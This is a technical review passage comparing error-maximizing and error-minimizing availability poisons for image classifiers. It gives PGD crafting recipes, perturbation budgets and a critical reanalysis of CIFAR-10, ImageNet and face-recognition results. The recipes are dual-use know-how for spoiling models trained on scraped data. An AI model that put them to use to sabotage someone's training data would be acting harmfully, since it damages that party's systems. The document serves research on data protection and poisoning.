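# Error-maximizing and error-minimizing availability poisons compared

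## How the two kinds of poison are made

An availability poison is a small change to the images of a training set that lowers the accuracy of any model later trained on them. The images look the same to a person and keep their correct labels. A neural network trained on them can score well on the altered images and still misclassify ordinary pictures of the same things. Two of the many methods for making these poisons, both from 2021, look like opposites. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) made error-maximizing poisons by using adversarial examples, which are images altered so that an already trained classifier misclassifies them, as training data. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) altered images so that a network's error on them falls close to zero, which leaves little error from which the network can learn what the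 pictures show. They call the alteration error-minimizing noise and an image with this noise an unlearnable example.

Researchers have never settled on one name for the whole class. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists "availability attacks", "generalization attacks" and "delusive attacks" alongside "unlearnable examples". The names vary partly because photographers can perturb their own pictures before posting them to protect their data, but an attacker can also slip pictures with the same perturbation into a rival's dataset. In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) follow the convention of treating the technique as a defence, but add that it can equally count as an attack, depending on who uses it and why. They also distinguish it from adversarial attacks in the usual sense, which alter a finished model's inputs at test time, and from backdoor attacks,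 which alter training data but plant a trigger pattern and leave accuracy on clean images intact.

### Poisoner, victim and budget

The poisoner perturbs a set of labelled images once and releases them. The victim collects the images and trains a new model on them. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) describe the poisoner as a data owner and the victim as an unauthorized user. Because the owner cannot predict which model the user will choose, the perturbations have to work against any model. Fowl and colleagues likewise assume that the poisoner knows neither the victim's architecture nor the training procedure. Huang and colleagues also assume that the owner can alter only their own share of the data, cannot influence training, and cannot revise an image after releasing it. In their main experiments, however,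 they perturb the entire training set, which gives the poisoner more control than these assumptions allow.

The victim model is the network that someone later trains on the poisoned images. The poisoner has no access to it, so the poisoner computes the perturbations on a substitute, called the crafting model or surrogate.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 training images. The usual network is ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. The measure of success is clean test accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images that the victim model classifies correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger poison. Random guessing gives 10%. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 reaches 94.56% in the experiments of Fowl and colleagues and just under 95% in those of Huang and colleagues.

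The perturbation budget, ε, caps the change to any single pixel value, and both groups set it to 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the poisoner may move each value up or down by at most 8. Huang and colleagues take this limit from earlier work on adversarial examples, where researchers regard changes of that size as imperceptible. For larger ImageNet photographs, they allow 16/255.

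Within the budget, the noise can be sample-wise or class-wise. Sample-wise noise gives each image its own perturbation, which means 50,000 perturbations for CIFAR-10. Class-wise noise gives all images in a class the same perturbation, so CIFAR-10 needs only ten, and the noise is tied to the label by construction. With sample-wise noise, no such link is obvious at first, and whether one exists anyway matters a good deal for explaining how the poisons work.

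Both families search for perturbations with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The method computes how the crafting model's loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value, moves every value by a fixed step α in the useful direction, and clips the result back into the budget:

x′ ← clip( x′ ± α · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x′) )

A plus sign raises the loss and a minus sign lowers it. The loss is normally cross-entropy, which is large when the network assigns a low probability to the label used. Huang and colleagues use a step size of α = ε/10, so a pixel can move from its original value to the edge of the budget in ten steps. Clipping then keeps it there unless the gradient changes sign.

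### The objective that neither method solves

What a poisoner wants is easy to write down. Let f(x; θ) be a network with weights θ, L its loss, and δᵢ the perturbation on training image xᵢ with label yᵢ. Then the ideal perturbations

maximize over δ: the average of L(f(x; θ(δ)), y) over clean test images,

where θ(δ) = the weights θ that minimize Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

with no entry of any δᵢ larger than ε. This is a two-level, or bilevel, problem. The lower level is the victim's training run on poisoned images. The upper level is the damage to the resulting model on clean ones. A poisoner does not have the victim's test images and would use held-out clean images in their place.

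δ affects the clean loss only through training. To improve δ by gradient steps, the poisoner must therefore know how changing each pixel value in the training set would change the final weights, and CIFAR-10 has about 154 million such values. One approach differentiates through the whole training run, which takes more memory and computation the longer the run is. Another assumes that training has reached an exact minimum and solves a system of linear equations involving the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) reports that, for a model with p weights, the time this takes grows as p³ and the memory as p². ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights, so its Hessian has more than 10¹⁴ entries and would take up about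 500 terabytes at ordinary precision. Some methods solve the system without writing out the matrix, but they still require the training problem to be solved precisely, and nobody trains a deep network to that precision.

Muñoz-González and colleagues got around this by stopping training after a fixed number of iterations and running the weight updates in reverse, which recovers the needed gradient without storing the whole run. The method worked at a small scale. In their spam and malware experiments, the neural network had one hidden layer of 10 neurons and was trained on 100 samples, and the attacker added at most 20 poisoned points.

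Nine years later, the direct route is better but still approximate. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) note in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* that inverting the Hessian exactly is still infeasible for modern models. They approximate the inverse layer by layer and scale the method as far as BERT, a language model from 2018. The neural tangent generalization attack, which Hapuarachchi and Xiong review, replaces the trained network with a formula for how an infinitely wide network would behave during training. Error-maximizing and error-minimizing poisons instead each replace the two-level objective with a problem that ordinary gradient steps can handle.

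### Error-maximizing poisons: attack a finished model

Fowl and colleagues first train a crafting model on clean images in the normal way, for 40 epochs (passes through the training set). They then freeze it. Call its weights φ. For each training image they look for the perturbation that

maximizes over δᵢ: L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; φ), yᵢ), within the budget ε.

Because φ stays fixed, no training run depends on δ, so the lower level of the original problem disappears and each image's perturbation can be searched for separately. An attacker would run the same search to fool the finished model at test time, but here the perturbed images go into a training set under their original labels. Fowl and colleagues use 250 PGD steps per image. They compute the gradients through differentiable data augmentation (random image transformations that gradients can pass through) so that the perturbation does not depend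 on the image staying unchanged.

The version above is untargeted: any wrong answer from the frozen model will do. The class-targeted version picks the wrong answer in advance. A fixed rule g assigns each class another class, and PGD

minimizes over δᵢ: L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; φ), g(yᵢ)), within the budget ε.

In the published experiments, the target class is the image's own class number plus three, wrapping around at ten. In CIFAR-10, airplane is class 0 and cat is class 3, so every airplane picture gets a perturbation that makes the frozen model classify it as a cat, while the dataset still labels it an airplane. Cat pictures are perturbed toward frog (class 6) in the same way, and so on for the other classes.

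The paper's repository, *adversarial poisons*, contains commands for the class-targeted and untargeted attacks, each with ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8. It describes the class-targeted attack as more powerful and the untargeted one as "more brittle". The untargeted attack depends much more on the perturbations' random starting point, so the repository supplies a pair of random seeds that worked well.

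Neither formula includes clean test images or the victim model. Experiments show that a perturbation that fools one trained network can also spoil the later training of a different network, but the error-maximizing formula does not guarantee this.

### Error-minimizing noise: train the noise and the model together

Huang and colleagues start from a crafting model with random weights and let the noise develop along with it. Their objective is

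minimize over θ: the average over training images of [ the minimum over δᵢ of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ], within the budget ε.

Error-minimizing noise is made by solving a min-min problem, in which the inner and outer steps both minimize the loss, whereas in adversarial training the inner step maximizes it.

1. Train the crafting model on M = 10 batches of images, with the current noise added.
2. Hold the model still and go through all the training images. For each, take T = 20 PGD steps with a minus sign, toward lower loss on the correct label, and clip the noise to the budget.
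3. Measure the model's error rate on the noisy training images. If it is below 1%, stop and keep the noise. Otherwise return to the first step with the noise and the weights as they now stand.

Class-wise noise follows the same loop with gentler settings. PGD takes one step per image, the shared perturbation accumulates over all the images of its class, and the loop ends once the error drops below 10%. Huang and colleagues chose the single step so that the shared pattern would not overfit to particular images. They computed the pattern on only a fifth of the training set, then added it to every image. The commands in their released code match these numbers, with a step size of 0.8 colour levels in both cases. M rises to 20 batches for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and to 100 for a subset of ImageNet.

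Huang and colleagues keep M small because, they say, the noise is effective only if the model's share of the optimization stays limited. They do not explain why, but a plausible reason is that a model with more time between noise updates would fit the images by their content, and the loss would fall without much help from the noise. PGD is less essential. They also solved the inner problem with L-BFGS instead and got noise that was only slightly weaker.

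Both levels of the min-min problem minimize the same quantity, so together they amount to one joint minimization over weights and noise. Papers often call the problem bilevel, which is true of its form but can mislead. In the ideal objective, the victim lowers one loss while the poisoner raises another, so the poisoner needs to know how the trained weights respond to a change in a pixel. The min-min problem removes both that conflict and that need. Huang and colleagues' algorithm lowers the training loss, whereas *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) defines the error-minimizing goal as the lowest possible loss on the test distribution after training. Taken literally, that definition would produce training data that helps the model perform well on the test distribution.

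Their paper gives two explanations for why this should hurt a victim. The first is that an image with near-zero loss produces almost no gradient, so it has little effect on training. The second is that the network learns to map the noise, rather than the picture, to the label. The first explanation is incomplete because the loss is near zero for the crafting model at the end of its loop, whereas a victim starts from fresh random weights, which give the same images an ordinary, high loss. Something in the noise has to bring that loss down quickly for the new network too, which points toward the second explanation.

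### Two differences at once

Error-maximizing and error-minimizing poisons differ in at least two ways, although their names reflect only the first. The gradient steps have opposite signs, and the crafting models are in different states. Error-maximizing poisons are made with a frozen model that was trained on clean data, while error-minimizing poisons are made with a model trained from scratch on the noisy images.

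| | Untargeted error-maximizing | Class-targeted error-maximizing | Error-minimizing (sample-wise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of each PGD step | raises the loss | lowers the loss | lowers the loss |
| Label in that loss | the correct one | a fixed wrong one, g(y) | the correct one |
| Crafting model | trained on clean images, then frozen | trained on clean images, then frozen | starts random, trains along with the noise |
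| PGD steps per image on CIFAR-10 | 250 | 250 | 20 in each round |
| End of the search | after the last step | after the last step | training error below 1% |

Whether a poison is made by maximizing or minimizing a loss does not reliably show which family it belongs to. The class-targeted poison belongs to the error-maximizing family because it makes the frozen model wrong about the true class, but it is made by minimizing a loss. Its PGD step differs from that of Huang and colleagues in the label used in the loss. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* even presents the class-targeted method as an extension of the error-minimizing idea, with a fixed, pretrained surrogate and target labels. The table omits hypocritical perturbations, which lower a frozen clean model's loss on the correct label.

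The published recipes also differ in smaller ways, such as the number of steps and the use of augmentation during crafting. If one recipe lowers clean test accuracy more than the other, the cause could be the label used in the loss, the state of the crafting model or how extensive the search for perturbations was.

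## Equal perturbation budgets: the experiments of 2021

In 2021 both groups tested both kinds of poison on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, 8/255, and reached opposite conclusions. Huang and colleagues made sample-wise error-maximizing noise by running 20 PGD steps per image against a pretrained ResNet-18. Networks trained on these images were robust to the noise, much as they were to small random noise. Error-minimizing noise lowered a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy to 19.93% in its sample-wise form and 16.42% in its class-wise form. Huang and colleagues concluded that error-minimizing noise was the only sample-wise noise that worked.

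Later that year, Fowl and colleagues ran 250 steps per image and reported test accuracy of 6.25% with the error-maximizing poison and 19.85% with error-minimizing noise. By their figures, the error-maximizing method, which Huang and colleagues had dismissed, was the strongest availability poison yet published.

The two papers report nearly the same victim accuracy under error-minimizing noise, 19.93% and 19.85%. Their results differ only for the error-maximizing poison, which leaves the victim nearly unharmed in one paper and pushes its accuracy below the 10% expected from random guessing in the other.

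Huang and colleagues had a reason to expect the first outcome. They argued that sample-wise noise can protect an image only by making its error so low that the model ignores it. Error-maximizing noise raises the error instead, and high-error images contribute more to training. The 6.25% result shows a gap in this argument, because a model can learn a great deal from a high-error image and still learn the wrong thing. There was already a hint of this in their own experiments, where the victim's clean test accuracy never rose above 50% with class-wise error-maximizing noise.

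### How much the number of steps explains

The usual explanation for the reversal is that 20 steps were too few. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* gives this explanation, and Fowl and colleagues' ablation (an experiment that changes one ingredient at a time) supports it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues later used the same code to run a wider set of attacks in the class-targeted version. They also tried a momentum variant, in which each step follows a running average of past gradients. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 victim at the end of training.

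| Experiment | Attack | Crafting model | Steps | Clean test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues | untargeted PGD | ResNet-18 | 50 | 16.53 |
| | | | 100 | 9.87 |
| | | | 250 | 6.25 |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | class-targeted PGD | ResNet-50 | 10 | 61.84 |
| | | ResNet-50 | 100 | 11.59 |
| | | ResNet-18 | 250 | 8.15 |
| | class-targeted, with momentum | ResNet-18 | 10 | 25.27 |
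| | | | 100 | 14.58 |
| | | | 250 | 12.36 |

More steps lowered final accuracy in every series. Fifty steps were enough to bring accuracy below the 19.85% reached with error-minimizing noise, so Fowl and colleagues did not need the full 250 to reverse the earlier conclusion.

Step count alone does not fully explain the gap, though. Fowl and colleagues' ablation starts at 50 steps and does not repeat Huang and colleagues' 20-step attack. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' ten-step PGD poison cut accuracy to 61.84%, and ten steps with momentum cut it to 25.27%. Both attacks did far more damage than Huang and colleagues' with half as many steps.

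One possible explanation is the choice of target. Huang and colleagues used the ordinary untargeted PGD attack, which is sensitive to its random starting point. Fowl and colleagues suspect that the starting point largely determines which wrong classes the images move toward. A short untargeted attack with an unlucky start could well produce a weak poison. Differentiable augmentation during crafting seems a less likely explanation. With a different optimizer, Fowl and colleagues got 6.17% with augmentation and 6.96% without it, although they tested this only for their full-length attack.

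Extra steps also do not necessarily let a pixel move further. Fu, He and colleagues (2022) re-implemented the 250-step attack in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* with steps of ε/125, which allow a total movement of 2ε. Twenty steps of ε/10, the step size that Huang and colleagues used for their error-minimizing noise, allow the same total. The longer attack recomputes the gradient more often, so it can follow the loss more closely.

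The attack's method and loss function matter as well as its length. Fowl and colleagues tried the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step, and the victim model still reached 76.35% accuracy. They also ran PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss instead of cross-entropy. This loss compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the others. A ResNet-18 trained on that poison reached 48.40% accuracy, and a GoogLeNet reached 19.25%. With a "feature explosion" loss, the ResNet-18 reached 83.26%, so a poison can fail even when the attack is iterative.

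Attacks that fool networks almost equally often at test time can differ greatly as poisons. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured how often each poison's images fooled four networks trained on clean data. Their 250-step PGD images succeeded 91.70% of the time on average, and images from an attack combining colour shifts, small spatial distortions and per-pixel changes succeeded 91.13% of the time. Training on the PGD images brought accuracy down to 8.15%, while training on the combined attack's images left it at 80.00%, even though that attack's colour and spatial changes are not held to the 8/255 limit.

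### Half the budget, and a selected result

Fowl and colleagues also halved the budget to 4/255. The untargeted poison then reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 40.14%, and the class-targeted one reduced it to 23.79%. At 8/255 the two were almost level, at 6.25% and 7.25%, so the advantage of targeting is much clearer at the smaller budget. The pattern held for all five victim architectures. VGG19, for example, ended at 52.97% with the untargeted poison and 28.49% with the class-targeted one.

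Neither Huang and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues report results for error-minimizing noise at 4/255, so these papers don't provide a ranking at that budget. The closest comparison is with error-minimizing noise at 8/255, twice the budget, which reached 19.93%, about four points below the class-targeted poison at 4/255. That is respectable for the class-targeted poison, but error-minimizing noise might also have lost little effectiveness at half the budget.

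The 6.25% in the headline comparison at 8/255 is a selected result, since Fowl and colleagues state in an appendix that their untargeted figures come from one of their "better performing poisoned datasets". The ±0.17 printed beside it therefore cannot reflect how much the poison varies from one crafting run to the next. Fowl and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that a social media company that holds the clean images can make several poisoned versions and release the best. Such selection is reasonable for a company, but it is a poor basis for comparing methods unless the rival noise is selected from the same number of attempts. The step ablation has the same weakness, since its last entry is the same 6.25%.

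The class-targeted result, 7.25%, is the better one to use because Fowl and colleagues call that attack more stable, and their remark about selection covers only the untargeted figures. Using 7.25% instead of 6.25% makes their lead smaller, but it is still large. Their claim to have lowered accuracy "by a factor of more than three" becomes a factor of about 2.7, and the factor is about 2.3 when compared with the class-wise noise of Huang and colleagues, at 16.42%.

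The ranking is the same for a second architecture, DenseNet-121, which both papers trained on poisons made with a ResNet-18. Its test accuracy was 6.22% after training on class-targeted error-maximizing images, compared with 20.25% for sample-wise and 14.71% for class-wise error-minimizing images. However, Huang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models for 60 epochs, while Fowl and colleagues trained theirs for 100.

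### ImageNet

The ImageNet experiments in the two 2021 papers share almost nothing except the victim model, a ResNet-18. Huang and colleagues used the first 100 classes and a budget of 16/255. For the sample-wise noise, they kept only a fifth of the images to save computation, which lowered the clean baseline to 60.42%. Fowl and colleagues poisoned all 1,000 classes, more than a million images, at 4/255 and 8/255. They crafted the poisons with a publicly available pretrained network.

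| Experiment | Poison | Classes | Budget | Accuracy after clean training (%) | After poisoned training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | error-minimizing, sample-wise | 100 | 16/255 | 60.42 | 12.20 |
| | error-minimizing, class-wise | 100 | 16/255 | 76.52 | 2.70 |
| Fowl and colleagues | error-maximizing, untargeted | 1,000 | 8/255 | 66.56 | 36.63 |
| | error-maximizing, class-targeted | 1,000 | 8/255 | 66.56 | 1.45 |
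| | error-maximizing, class-targeted | 1,000 | 4/255 | 66.56 | 3.57 |
| Fu and colleagues | error-minimizing | 100 | 8/255 | 80.66 | 1.26 |
| | error-maximizing, class-targeted | 100 | 8/255 | 80.66 | 9.10 |

The accuracies of 1.45% under the class-targeted error-maximizing poison and 12.20% under the sample-wise error-minimizing noise are not directly comparable, because the first is for 1,000 classes, where guessing gives 0.1%, and the second is for 100 classes, where guessing gives 1%. Relative to guessing, the error-minimizing noise was slightly more effective, leaving accuracy at about 12 times chance rather than about 14. Relative to clean accuracy, the class-targeted poison was well ahead, and it had half the perturbation budget. Neither comparison corrects for the difference in training data.

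Fowl and colleagues' own experiments allow a much cleaner comparison. Their untargeted poison narrowly beat the class-targeted one on CIFAR-10 but left the ImageNet victim model at 36.63% accuracy. Error-maximizing poisons therefore work on ImageNet mainly in their class-targeted version.

Only Fu and colleagues compared the two families on the same ImageNet images at the same budget. Error-minimizing noise was more effective, reducing test accuracy to 1.26%, compared with 9.10% for error-maximizing noise. At 16/255, the figures were 1.10% and 3.96%. They ran the error-maximizing attack for only 100 steps on this dataset instead of 250, which may have weakened it. On CIFAR-10, going from 100 to 250 steps improved the attack by three or four percentage points.

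### Faces

Fowl and colleagues also report that error-maximizing noise worked better on face recognition. They used a task from Huang and colleagues, in which a few people protect their own photographs inside a much larger collection. Huang and colleagues added error-minimizing noise to the images of 50 of the 10,575 identities in the WebFace dataset, then trained an Inception-ResNet on the whole dataset. The model recognized clean photographs of the protected people only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues lowered the rate for protected people to 8% with class-targeted error-maximizing noise at the same budget.

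The two poisoners started with different knowledge. Huang and colleagues generated their noise with a ResNet-18 and photographs of 100 people from CelebA, a separate dataset, to simulate a user with only a small collection of faces. Fowl and colleagues used a model pretrained on WebFace, the dataset that also supplied the victim's training images. Such a model has learned detailed features of the faces in that dataset, and may have been trained on the protected people. An ordinary user could not count on having one, though a social media company might.

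The 16% and 86% in Fowl and colleagues' table match the earlier paper's figures exactly, which suggests that they copied the figures instead of running the error-minimizing method again. Both groups chose their 50 identities at random, so the protected people were probably different. The drop from 16% to 8% could therefore come from the type of noise, the better-informed crafting model or the choice of people, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

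### What happened when others reran both

CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is the only setting that several groups have repeated. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reran both methods from the published code, but had to make the class-targeted poison themselves because Fowl and colleagues had released only an untargeted set. They compare their 8.15% with the published 6.25%, which they mistakenly attribute to the targeted attack instead of the untargeted one. The published figure for the targeted attack is 7.25%, so their result is within one percentage point of the original.

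Two papers from 2026 report newer runs of both methods. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reran them with the original groups' official code. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues compared nine poisons, including these two. They label the error-maximizing one AP, for adversarial poisoning, a name that covers both the targeted and untargeted versions. Every figure below is the clean test accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-18 after standard training.

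| Experiment | Error-maximizing | Error-minimizing | Stronger poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | little effect (untargeted, 20 steps) | 19.93 | error-minimizing |
| Fowl and colleagues | 6.25 (untargeted), 7.25 (class-targeted) | 19.85 | error-maximizing |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 8.15 (class-targeted) | 32.83 | error-maximizing |
| Fu and colleagues | 22.51 (class-targeted) | 13.20 | error-minimizing |
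| *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, random crops and flips | 19.11 (class-targeted) | 24.82 | error-maximizing |
| *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, no augmentation | 35.90 (class-targeted) | 21.43 | error-minimizing |
| Zhu and colleagues | 11.21 | 24.17 | error-maximizing |

Different researchers' figures for error-minimizing noise range from 13.20% to 32.83%. This spread of almost 20 points is larger than the gap between the two families in most rows. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used Huang and colleagues' code but got a sample-wise poison 13 points weaker than the original. Their class-wise version, at 19.19%, was much closer to the published 16.42%. They trained the victim longer and with a higher initial learning rate, which may explain some of the difference.

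The runs by Fu and colleagues are the exception among those with a full-length attack and ordinary augmentation. They built both poisons themselves, and both differ from the originals. For error-minimizing noise, they trained the crafting model for a fixed 5,000 iterations and then computed the noise from the finished model, instead of keeping the noise that had built up during training. This procedure seems to make a stronger poison. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the victim model's accuracy to 1.60%, compared with 14.81% for Huang and colleagues' sample-wise noise.

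Their result for the error-maximizing poison is harder to explain. The attack used 250 steps, class targets and differentiable augmentation, as in the original, yet the victim model still reached 22.51% accuracy instead of 7.25%. The formula in their appendix maximizes the loss on the target label, whereas Fowl and colleagues minimize it. Taken literally, the formula would push each image away from its target class. It may be a misprint, but if the code also maximized this loss, the 22.51% comes from a different and probably weaker attack.

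The ranking of the two methods in Fu and colleagues' experiments also changes with the budget. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the error-maximizing poison reached 11.29% and error-minimizing noise 16.84%. Error-minimizing noise was thus weaker than at 8/255, despite having twice the budget. The best possible poison cannot get worse as the budget grows, because any perturbation that fits within 8/255 also fits within 16/255. A change of three or four points at this level therefore reflects how a particular search turned out more than what the method can do.

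The groups also aim for different victim accuracies. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* reports that Huang and colleagues and Fu and colleagues consider a poison better the closer the victim comes to random guessing, while Fowl and colleagues and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues want the lowest accuracy possible. An accuracy of 6.25% is better than 10% by the second standard but worse by the first, because a model that scores below chance has learned something systematic. The poisons in this table rank the same by either standard, because whichever poison has the lower accuracy is also closer to 10%.

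For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a full-length attack and the usual crops and flips, the error-maximizing poison is stronger in four of the five papers that ran the comparison. Two of those four results are not independent of each other, because Fowl, Goldblum, Geiping and Goldstein worked on both the original paper and Sandoval-Segura's rerun. In the other three papers, the error-maximizing poison leads by about 6 and 13 points in two and trails by about 9 in the third. The lead also depends on augmentation, since it disappeared in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* when the victim trained without it.

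So there is a modest case that the error-maximizing poison is stronger on this one benchmark, if accuracy is measured at the end of training. That case does not extend to datasets with more classes. Fu and colleagues' equal-budget tests favour error-minimizing noise on both CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset, but they compare a strengthened version of that noise with a doubtful copy of the error-maximizing method. On CIFAR-100, training on their error-maximizing poison gave 13.75% accuracy, about a point below the 14.81% that Huang and colleagues had reported for the original sample-wise error-minimizing noise.

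## Early stopping: final accuracy against peak accuracy

The rankings above use accuracy at the end of training, but a victim can use early stopping, a common practice of saving the network after each epoch and keeping the copy that scores best on held-out images. If a poisoned network does fairly well at epoch 8 and fails at epoch 100, the victim may be able to keep the earlier copy.

For each of 25 CIFAR-10 poisons, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recorded the clean test accuracy after 100 epochs (final accuracy) and the highest clean test accuracy at any epoch (peak accuracy). Each victim model was a ResNet-18 trained with a learning rate of 0.1, cut to 0.01 at epoch 50. Fourteen of the poisons were synthetic, meaning they used random class-wise patterns, such as a grid of coloured squares, and needed no model to craft them.

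| Poison | Peak accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Error-maximizing, 250 steps | 57.30 | 8.15 |
| Error-maximizing, 100 steps | 45.02 | 11.59 |
| Error-maximizing with momentum, 250 steps | 70.20 | 12.36 |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 33.77 | 32.83 |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 33.22 | 19.19 |
| Random, 4 coloured squares | 24.51 | 11.45 |
| Random, a separate colour for each pixel | 66.58 | 11.64 |

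The 250-step error-maximizing poison beats sample-wise error-minimizing noise by almost 25 points when measured by final accuracy, but loses to it by almost 24 points when measured by peak accuracy.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe the 250-step poison as seven times less effective if the victim stops training at epoch 8. That figure is the ratio of peak to final accuracy, and it overstates how much the poison weakens. A network trained on clean images reaches about 94% accuracy. The poison lowers that by roughly 86 points at the end of training and still lowers it by about 37 points at the peak.

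With sample-wise error-minimizing noise, final accuracy is less than a point below peak accuracy, partly because this copy of the noise was unusually weak. Accuracy falls 14 points from its peak with the class-wise version, so models trained on data with error-minimizing noise can also gain accuracy early in training and then lose it.

### Other learning curves

In 2021, Huang and colleagues plotted accuracy throughout training. With either sample-wise or class-wise error-minimizing noise, their victim model stayed below 23%, about ten points below the peaks reported later. They also noted that stopping at around epoch 15 could avoid the effect of class-wise random noise. Their curves give no useful peak for sample-wise error-maximizing noise, because their 20-step version barely lowered the model's accuracy at any stage.

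Their transfer experiments also show early learning. In one, they made noise for the ship pictures in CIFAR-10 and added those pictures to CIFAR-100 as an extra class. Early in training, the network recognized about 60% of clean ships, but it later lost this ability. In another, they made class-wise noise on ImageNet and applied it to CIFAR-10, and the networks learned some useful features in the first epoch.

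Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) give the fullest later comparison, in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*. They trained five architectures, including a vision transformer (ViT), which is not built on convolutions. Final accuracy is the accuracy after 100 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.1. Highest accuracy is the best at any epoch across four runs, with initial learning rates from 0.1 down to 0.0001. Each cell gives final accuracy, then highest accuracy, in percent.

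| Victim | Error-minimizing, sample-wise | Error-minimizing, class-wise | Error-maximizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 9.43 / 45.20 | 10.00 / 51.24 | 8.21 / 62.40 |
| ResNet-18 | 10.09 / 40.80 | 10.01 / 49.03 | 7.19 / 62.03 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 10.10 / 35.84 | 10.31 / 38.04 | 8.39 / 50.70 |
| DenseNet-121 | 10.05 / 47.81 | 11.61 / 48.37 | 39.77 / 68.28 |
| ViT | 10.35 / 56.64 | 26.22 / 63.42 | 64.15 / 64.21 |

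The error-maximizing poison has the highest peak accuracy for all five victims, between 8 and 21 points above sample-wise error-minimizing noise. This supports the earlier ranking by peak accuracy, even though the training settings differ and the error-minimizing noise is a much stronger version. The results give less support to the ranking by final accuracy. The error-maximizing poison's final accuracy is lower on three architectures, by no more than three points, and much higher on the other two. On DenseNet-121 it is 39.77%, far above the 6.22% that Fowl and colleagues reported for the same architecture.

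The results also weaken any claim that error-minimizing noise resists early stopping. Peak accuracy under this noise ranges from about 36% to 63%, well above the 23% maximum in the 2021 curves. Zhu, Yu and Gao found that the smallest learning rate, 0.0001, gave much higher peaks than 0.01. On CIFAR-100 with sample-wise error-minimizing noise, a ResNet-18 peaked at 34.66%, about half of what clean training achieves, and ended at 1.00%. They report no error-maximizing result for that dataset.

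Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, separately tested whether the optimizer affects final accuracy by training a ResNet-18 with nine combinations of optimizer and learning-rate schedule. They capped the overall size of each perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. Final accuracy averaged 16.6% with the error-maximizing poison and 22.96% with error-minimizing noise, and it varied more across combinations with the error-minimizing noise.

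### Poisons that the network learns sooner

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that peak accuracy depends on how fast a network learns the poison. For each poison, they recorded the first epoch at which the training loss fell below 0.5, meaning the network gave the correct label a probability of about 60% on a typical image. Poisons that reached this point sooner had lower peak accuracy.

A plausible explanation is that the network learns what the pictures show only while doing so can still reduce the loss, so a poison that lowers the loss quickly leaves it less time to learn.

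This would fit the difference between the two families. The crafting model for error-minimizing noise is at an early stage of training, whereas the error-maximizing objective does not reward an effect in the first few epochs. Nobody has isolated this difference, so this explanation remains a guess.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. Nearly 85% of the poisons reach it by epoch 10, which leaves only coarse differences in speed, and the paper shows the relationship in a scatter plot without a correlation coefficient. Failed poisons may also account for part of the trend. An attack that only shifts colours left the victim with a peak accuracy of 87.09%. When a poison is this ineffective, the network has to lower its loss by learning the pictures, much as it would on clean data, so it learns slowly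 and reaches high accuracy.

To show that speed causes the low peak, an experiment would have to change only how quickly a network learns the noise. The synthetic poisons come closest to this. In one series, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built smooth patterns from a growing number of frequencies. The more complex patterns took longer to learn and generally had higher peaks, up to 75.96% for the most complex. In a second series, made of coloured squares, they report that the network generally learned patterns with more squares faster. Yet the peak was lowest with 4 or 16 squares, at about 24.5%, and rose again to 66.58% when every pixel had its own colour. The squares therefore don't fit a simple rule that patterns learned faster give lower peaks.

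The autoregressive poison was a more direct attempt to use the idea. Its designers wanted noise that would be easy to learn, so they computed each pixel's perturbation as a fixed weighted sum of its neighbours' perturbations, with different weights for each class. A three-layer network with hand-set weights can classify this noise perfectly. The poison works well by final accuracy, which is 11.75% for a ResNet-18. But when Zhu, Yu and Gao tested it, the ResNet-18 peaked at 65.70%, slightly above the 62.03% for the error-maximizing poison. Noise that is simple for a hand-built network may still take a ResNet-18 several epochs to learn, so the result does not refute the correlation. However, a designer cannot infer a low peak from the simplicity of the noise and has to measure the whole training curve.

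### Do stronger attacks make stronger poisons?

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks do not reliably make better poisons, even though the reversal of 2021 came with a longer attack. They tested two kinds of strength, the number of attack steps and transfer, which is how often an attack's images fool trained networks other than the one used to make them.

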